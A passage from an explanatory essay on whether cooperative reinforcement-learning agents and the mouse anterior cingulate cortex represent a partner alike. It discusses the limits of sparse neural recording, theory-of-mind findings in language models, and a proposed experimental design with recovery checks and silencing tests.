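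In Han and colleagues' maze, mice and agents succeeded at similar rates but behaved very differently. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the agents reached their goal in about 80%. The mice explored 77% of the arena, while the agents explored only 21%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, compared with none of the agents'. The mice also began avoiding the predator after a single puff of air, while the agents typically needed several.

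Han and colleagues then made two changes to the agents' learning. They multiplied the penalty for being caught by 200 when the agents learned from stored experiences, and they penalised situations where the choice of action mattered a great deal. In ordinary learning of this kind, the target for an action's value is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value Q of the best next action. The modified target is

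r + γ(Q − α Var)

where γ is the discount, Var is the variance of Q across the possible next actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four actions in one place have values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, while in another they have values of 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. The best action is equally good in both places, but the variances are 0.01 and 0.64. If α is 0.5, the first place is worth 0.795 and the second only 0.48, so the agent learns to avoid places where a mistake would be costly.

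The modified agents paused in about 32% of runs and took an average of 13.9 steps to finish, close to the mice's 14.0 and about twice the standard agents' 7.1. The overlap between the places that mice and agents visited rose from 21% to 86%, but this measure does not include how often they visited each place, and the agents still followed the walls less than the mice did. Because the researchers designed the changes to make the agents more like mice, the improvement is weak evidence that mice learn by the same rule.

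Cooperating agents are better matched to mice by skill than by hours of practice. A researcher could compare each mouse with an agent saved from the point in training when it coordinated about as well as the mouse. Training agents on other social tasks first would give them some prior experience of partners, though not the same experience a mouse has. Neither step is needed to support the narrower claim that the trained mice and agents carry the same information.

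### A few hundred neurons out of millions

Researchers can read every unit in an artificial agent, but the microscope recorded only about 375 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, or one in 190,000, all from one region.

If a decoder can read the partner's position from those 375 neurons, the unrecorded neurons do not undermine that result. They are a much bigger problem for claims about dynamics. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated circuits whose workings they knew, fitted models to the activity of a few of the neurons, and checked whether the models worked in the same way as the circuits.

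The first example used two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which stores the total along a line of fixed points. The other was a feedforward chain, in which activity passes from one stage to the next and no stage sustains itself. Models fitted to 5% of the neurons reproduced the recorded activity of both circuits very well. But both models contained a line attractor, which the chain does not have. In each model, the longest-lasting pattern of activity decayed at least 64 times more slowly than the next.

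A simpler chain shows how this can happen. Suppose a pulse travels along 100 neurons, one per step, and each of them also excites a 101st neuron. That neuron retains nothing from one step to the next, but it stays active for 100 steps because the others excite it in turn. If the microscope captures only the 101st neuron, a model that predicts its activity from its own previous activity will estimate that 99% carries over at each step, as if the neuron sustained itself.

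The same illusion could arise in a waiting mouse, whose recorded neurons might seem to latch into a "wait" state when unrecorded neurons are actually timing the wait. Delay embedding, the step in DSA that uses past activity to make up for missing neurons, did not appear to distinguish Qian and colleagues' two circuits either. Their fitted models did recover true line attractors, even from a small sample. Finding a line attractor in a recording is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a chain can look like one.

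Briefly silencing a neuron can help tell the two apart. If an experimenter silences the 101st neuron for one step, the chain will switch it back on at the next, whereas a neuron that depended on its own previous activity would stay off. The result would be harder to interpret in a mouse, since other neurons could restore a self-sustaining pattern too, but it would still test the fitted model's predictions.

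Information about how neurons connect can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish brain in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model wrongly attributed the second population's activity mostly to connections within that population. A model that included a map of which neurons in the first population connect to which in the second, without the strengths of those connections, recovered the correct interactions. The recordings of cooperating mice did not include such a map.

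*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that neural dynamics reconstructed from very sparse samples can be far from the true dynamics, even when the equations are known. Researchers could at least test how misleading a small sample would be in an agent by hiding all but 13 of its 256 units (5%) and checking whether the analysis still correctly identifies how the agent waits.

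An agent is also a complete system, whereas the ACC is one part of a brain. The agent's single hidden layer has to locate the port, track the partner and choose each movement. In a mouse, other regions share that work, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of them may use information that the ACC has combined. The agent's overall geometry could therefore differ from the ACC's even if both represent the partner in the same way. Researchers could build agents with several connected modules and compare one module with the ACC, but they would need to choose that module before seeing which matched best.

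### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

In the agents of Jiang and colleagues, one unit can excite some units and inhibit others, because the recurrent weights in W can be positive or negative. A modeller can build in the biological rule, that a cell generally does only one or the other, by writing

W = |M| D

where M is a table of trainable numbers, |M| removes their minus signs, and D assigns each unit a +1 or a −1. The activity of a ReLU unit is never negative, so a unit with +1 can only excite other units and a unit with −1 can only inhibit them.

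Satisfying this rule does not necessarily make an agent's representations more like a brain's. A modeller could replace each unit in a trained agent with two copies that receive the same input, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The excitatory copies would carry all the positive connections and the inhibitory copies all the negative ones. The new network, with 512 units, would satisfy the rule but behave exactly as before. Its geometry would also be the same apart from overall size, because each unit's activity would appear twice. To test whether cell types affect the solution, a modeller would have to train the network under the rule, preferably with inhibitory units in the minority, as in the cortex.

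Unlike neurons, the units in the original agents are not divided into types, and this difference matters most for claims about causal role. No ablation in these agents corresponds to silencing only a mouse's glutamatergic neurons. The agents also cannot reproduce the difference between GABAergic and glutamatergic neurons in how much activity interacting mice share.

The mouse data would also need to separate the two cell types. Jiang and colleagues imaged ACC neurons using a genetic switch that works in neurons generally, so there are no type-specific recordings from this task to compare with an agent, even one with realistic cell types.

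### Would the findings carry over to language models?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, most of it written by people, and that text contains many descriptions of what people believe and want. They use many attention heads to look up information from earlier in the text, rather than carrying everything forward in one small hidden state. A "hold" unit in a 256-unit agent is therefore weak evidence of how a language model would keep track of a partner. Comparing language models with humans is more useful, because experimenters can give both the same stories.

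In a false-belief story, Tom sees a jar on a table. After he leaves, someone moves it to a cupboard. To say where Tom thinks the jar is, a listener has to separate his belief from reality. For *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 people as they listened to such stories. Forty-nine neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones, and a decoder using them was 78% accurate (chance was 50%).

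To test whether these neurons were responding to any mismatch between past and present, the researchers asked about things such as a photograph of the jar taken before someone moved it. Like Tom's belief, the photograph is out of date, but it involves no mind. The belief decoder's accuracy fell to chance (50%) on these questions. It also fell to chance on questions that asked people to imagine holding false beliefs themselves. The neurons therefore seemed to carry information specifically about other people's beliefs.

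Language models seem to solve the problem in a more general way. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, stories about outdated beliefs and photographs, as well as short Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. They then patched the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how far the model's answer shifted. The heads that detected outdated beliefs were largely the same ones that detected outdated photographs and outdated copies in code. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code.

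The researchers then altered 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs by adding the average change in activity between up-to-date and outdated prompts. The change from photograph prompts shifted the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 points on its internal scale of preference, compared with 20.9 for the change from belief prompts and 15.6 for the change from code prompts. Transfer was weaker in some other directions. For example, the change from code prompts had only 23% as much effect on photograph answers as the change from photograph prompts.

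People and the model can therefore both distinguish true from false beliefs, but they appear to organise the information differently. This contrast is only suggestive, because the human study decoded activity while the model study altered it. Other parts of the human brain may contain general mismatch detectors. Sahin and colleagues used simple stories and two older models, and they do not rule out additional belief-specific mechanisms in the model. Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) had already drawn a parallel between language models and single neurons in the human brain in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, and the photograph test is a demanding check on any such parallel.

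*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes one mechanism by which language models store and retrieve beliefs. The model attaches the same label to a stored piece of information and to the later point in the text where it uses that information, and attention heads match the two labels. A small recurrent agent has no stored text to look back at, so it would have to keep the belief in its hidden state. The two systems could therefore give the same answers with very different dynamics.

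In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to find representations of a story character's beliefs in two small language models. Altering activity along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, so the representations probably affected behaviour. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these representations shifted with changes in wording that should not have mattered, while the representation of what was true stayed fairly stable. A similarity score between such a model and a brain could therefore depend on how the researcher phrased the story.

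A model's description of its strategy is not a reliable guide to its behaviour either. When Han and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to control the simulated mouse, its output described moving cautiously, but it headed into the arena without pausing, much as the standard agents did. They ran only a few trials, and newer models may behave differently.

Even a close match between a language model and a human brain would be hard to interpret, because the model could have learned human ways of describing beliefs from its training text. The small cooperating agents never saw human text or mouse data, so any resemblance to the ACC must come from the task, the network's design or how it learned.

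## What experiment would test the claim?

One testable claim is that cooperative agents organise and use information about a partner's distance as the mouse ACC does, and that the resemblance is closer than the task and the agents' inputs can explain. Seven steps would test this with existing tools. Much of the computer work comes before the new recordings, because it could show that the recordings would not settle the question.

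### 1. Give mice and agents the same conditions

Jiang and colleagues used several control conditions, but their main text leaves gaps in what we can compare.

| Condition | Results for mice | Results for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, partner visible | Behaviour and ACC activity | Behaviour and unit activity |
| Joint reward, partner out of sight | Behaviour and ACC activity | Behaviour only |
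| Separate rewards | Behaviour only | Behaviour and unit activity |
| Unilateral reward | Behaviour only | None |

The unilateral condition is especially useful for testing the claim because both mice can see each other equally well, but only the second mouse's reward depends on its partner. If a mouse represents its partner because its reward depends on the partner, the neural signal for the partner should weaken in the first mouse and persist in the second.

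The second mice in the original study never did better than chance, perhaps because they had not trained for joint rewards first. The new study should therefore train pairs of mice and pairs of agents for joint rewards, then switch them to unilateral ones. The switch should take only a few days, so that researchers can follow the same neurons throughout. Zhang, Phi and colleagues matched individual neurons between two sessions in which a mouse met different partners, but Jiang and colleagues could not follow neurons through 30 days of training.

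The task also needs a change that stops pairs from relying on timing and separates the two mice's positions. On a random half of the trials, a small gate could hold one mouse near its water port for a few seconds. A fixed rhythm would then fail, and the other mouse would often be ready while its partner was far away. The original imaging sessions ran for 10 to 60 minutes to collect at least 20 to 70 trials, so a session of 40 trials would provide about 20 with a delay. For agents, the equivalent is freezing one of them for a random number of steps.

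### 2. Train rival agents

One successful design can't show which of its features matter. The researchers should vary three of them:

- **Input:** coordinates on a map, the partner's position relative to the agent, or a limited field of view.
- **Architecture:** the original recurrent network or one of two gated types, GRU and LSTM, which learn what to keep in memory. Zhang, Phi and colleagues used both in their additional tasks.
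- **Partners:** one regular partner or a changing pool.

This gives 18 designs. Training ten pairs of each design with joint rewards and another ten with separate rewards requires 360 pairs. At 32 million steps per pair, as in the original two phases, a computer that simulates 10,000 steps a second would need about 13 days.

Jiang and colleagues also penalised large recurrent weights during training. That penalty could make the networks' geometry more similar whether or not the agents cooperate, so the experiment should include some agents trained without it.

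Three baselines would help explain a good score: untrained networks, agents trained for separate rewards, and partner-blind agents. If the partner-blind agents match the partner-related activity in a mouse's brain, something is wrong with the analysis.

### 3. Check whether the scores can find a known answer

One test is whether the scores would pick out an agent that really did work like the mouse. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran a test of this kind on image-recognition networks in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They treated a known network as the brain, sampled 3,000 units from each layer as if they were neurons, and compared them with six candidate networks. One candidate always had the same architecture as the network standing in for the brain, usually with separately trained weights.

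Regression usually gave the right candidate the highest score, but for several layers a wrong one scored higher. In one case, the target network had no recurrent connections, but the highest-scoring candidate did. If the target had been a real brain, researchers might have inferred feedback connections that did not exist. CKA ranked the right candidate first in these tests, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

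These conditions were much easier than those of a real recording, because the activity had no noise and the right answer was among the candidates. In a harder test, the researchers left the exact architecture out of the candidates and asked whether they could identify its broad family from the scores. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, and the two families' scores overlapped in most layers.

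Han and colleagues summarise how well a score separates candidates with an identifiability index:

I = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the right candidate's score and b is the average score of the wrong ones. If a is 0.80 and b is 0.60, the index is 0.14. But the average can hide a mistake. If three wrong candidates score 0.82, 0.40 and 0.40, the index rises to 0.19 even though one of them scored higher than the right one. The researchers should also count how often the right candidate comes first.

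For the cooperation study, researchers would treat an agent of each of the 18 designs in turn as if it were the mouse. They would hide most of its units, add noise, blur its activity as calcium imaging does, and limit the number of trials. They would then score separately trained agents of every design against it. Guessing would pick the right design one time in 18. If the scores usually identify the input format but rarely the architecture, researchers can use the mouse recordings only to answer questions about input format.

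The researchers should repeat the check with the correct design left out, since no agent will be exactly like a mouse. They can also use the check to choose the trials. Han and colleagues found that realistic images distinguished networks better than textures and noise did, although the texture set was much smaller, with 135 images instead of about 3,000. Similarly, simulations could show whether trials with the gate distinguish cooperative agents better than ordinary trials do.

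### 4. Fix the analysis before opening the mouse data

With 18 designs, four scores and five possible time lags, researchers could make 360 comparisons, and about 18 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. They should therefore publish a dated plan that names one score for geometry and one for dynamics, chosen because they did well in the recovery check. The plan should also specify the time lag and which trials count.

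The main test should use only the activity left after removing the effects of the mouse's own position, posture and movement. The 75 features that Zhang, Phi and colleagues tracked would make this possible. For agents, the researchers would remove the effects of the agent's own position and latest action.

With the gate, this removal discards less of the variance in the partner's position. If the two mice's positions correlate at 0.6, linearly removing one mouse's position also removes 36% of the variance in its partner's position, compared with only 4% at a correlation of 0.2.

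Correcting for posture can also discard real information, because a mouse may turn its head to follow its partner. The researchers should report the result with and without the correction. A match that appears only without the correction might come from posture.

### 5. Measure how well one mouse predicts another

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a model should match both behaviour and internal representations as closely as careful biological measurements allow. A practical limit here is how well one mouse's partner-related neural activity predicts another's in the same conditions.

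The agents trained for separate rewards set the baseline. Suppose they score 0.20, two mice score 0.50 with each other, and a cooperative agent scores 0.41. The cooperative agent has covered 70% of the distance between the baseline and the mice. If the mice score only 0.22 with each other, that distance is just 0.02, and a cooperative agent would be hard to distinguish from the baseline.

An agent's units have no recording noise, so they might predict a mouse's neural activity better than another mouse's neurons can. For a fair comparison, the researchers should sample the agent's units and add noise to them. Even then, predicting the activity as well as another mouse's neurons do would not prove that the agent and the brain work alike. In Han and colleagues' study, AlexNet, a standard image network, predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex at least as well as it predicted another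 AlexNet.

The researchers would compare behaviour separately from neural activity. For each combination of the two distances, they would measure how often a mouse waits, approaches its port or pokes, then test whether an agent predicts those choices as well as another mouse does. An agent that waits at the wrong distances would fail this test even if its units matched the neurons well.

### 6. Predict a condition that the fit never included

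Testing a model on held-out ordinary trials is too easy. In the simulated zebrafish study, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, an automated search found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on new kinds of visual stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts.

A better test would briefly hide the partner while a mouse waits. A divider made of electrically switchable glass could turn opaque for three seconds while background noise masks the partner's sounds. The gate would keep the partner away throughout, so waiting would always be correct.

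The researchers would fit the mapping from an agent's units to a mouse's neurons on trials with the partner visible, then leave it unchanged. Next, they would replay the mice's paths to the agent, remove the partner's position for the same three seconds, and use the mapping to predict the neurons' activity. The predicted waiting pattern should persist if the agent latches and fade if it recomputes.

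The gap must be long enough for the calcium glow to fade. If the glow halves every half second, less than 2% remains after three seconds. Agents with a limited field of view are particularly useful here because they will already have lost sight of partners during training. An agent that has always seen its partner might fail only because the missing input is unfamiliar.

### 7. Predict the effect of silencing, then test it

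Zhang, Phi and colleagues say it is technically challenging to remove particular shared dimensions from an animal's neural activity. Silencing the whole ACC with light is much easier, and choosing when to silence it can make the prediction specific.

Suppose the researchers silence the ACC for the first second of the three-second gap. On other trials, they silence it while the partner remains visible but far away. The two simple mechanisms predict different behaviour after the light goes off:

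| Mechanism | Silencing | Partner visible | Partner out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latching | No | Keeps waiting | Keeps waiting |
| Latching | Yes | Resumes waiting | May poke too early |
| Recomputing | No | Keeps waiting | May poke too early |
| Recomputing | Yes | Resumes waiting | May poke too early |

Silencing should therefore cause lasting impairment in a latching mouse only when the mouse can't see its partner. General sluggishness or distraction would probably affect its behaviour whether or not it could see its partner. The researchers would run the same test on the best-matching agent by briefly weakening a random share of its units, and would publish the predicted size of the effect before testing any mice. Software that tracks the mice, not an experimenter, should trigger the light.

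The experiment doesn't need to be large. If silencing raised the share of early pokes from 30% to 50%, about 90 trials with silencing and 90 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials from the same mouse are not fully independent, so the experiment would need somewhat more trials than this.

If silencing the ACC has no effect, another region may store the decision to wait. That result would count against a shared role for the ACC, but some other part of the mouse brain could still work like the agent.

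### What each outcome would show

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The scores can't identify known agents in step 3 | The recordings can't settle the question, whatever the mouse scores are |
| Mice hardly predict one another's partner-related activity | The mice may have no common structure for an agent to share, or the recordings may be too noisy |
| Cooperative agents match mice no better than the baselines do | Evidence against a shared structure that comes from learning to cooperate |
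| All cooperative designs beat the baselines by similar amounts | Learning the task produces the similarity, and these design choices matter little |
| One cooperative design comes close to the mouse-to-mouse score and clearly beats the others | Evidence for shared geometry beyond what the task requires |
| That design fails when the partner disappears | Evidence against shared dynamics, even if the geometry matches |
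| It predicts the hidden-partner trials but not the effect of silencing | Evidence for shared dynamics, but against the same causal role in the ACC |
| It predicts both | Good evidence that mouse and agent share a mechanism for tracking a partner while waiting |

The third result would most weaken the original interpretation, provided the scores had passed the recovery check and the mice did predict one another, because an agent with no reason to cooperate would have resembled the ACC just as well. The last result would still apply only to this task and this brain region.

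### What researchers could do now

Jiang and colleagues have put the code for their cooperative agents on GitHub, along with tools for tracking mice and analysing calcium recordings. Another group could use the agent code to train the rival agents, run the recovery check and work out what each design predicts for the hidden-partner and silencing tests. To fill the gaps in the agent results, the group could also train agents with unilateral rewards and measure their partner representations when the partner disappears.

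The mouse half of the experiment is harder to start. The study's availability statement says the data needed to understand its conclusions are in the article and its supplement, but it names no repository for the raw recordings. With those recordings, researchers could already measure how well neural activity in each of the 34 imaged mice predicts activity in the others, and compare the agents with the mice, both when the partner is visible and when it is hidden. The article by Zhang, Phi and colleagues refers readers to its page at *Nature* for data and code. The mice in that study had no cooperative task, so their recordings could help test the corrections for posture and noise but not the main claim.

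The separate-reward, unilateral, brief-hiding and silencing tests all need new experiments. Only 12 of the original 38 pairs became strong cooperators after 30 sessions, so a laboratory should expect to train about three pairs for each strongly cooperating pair it needs.
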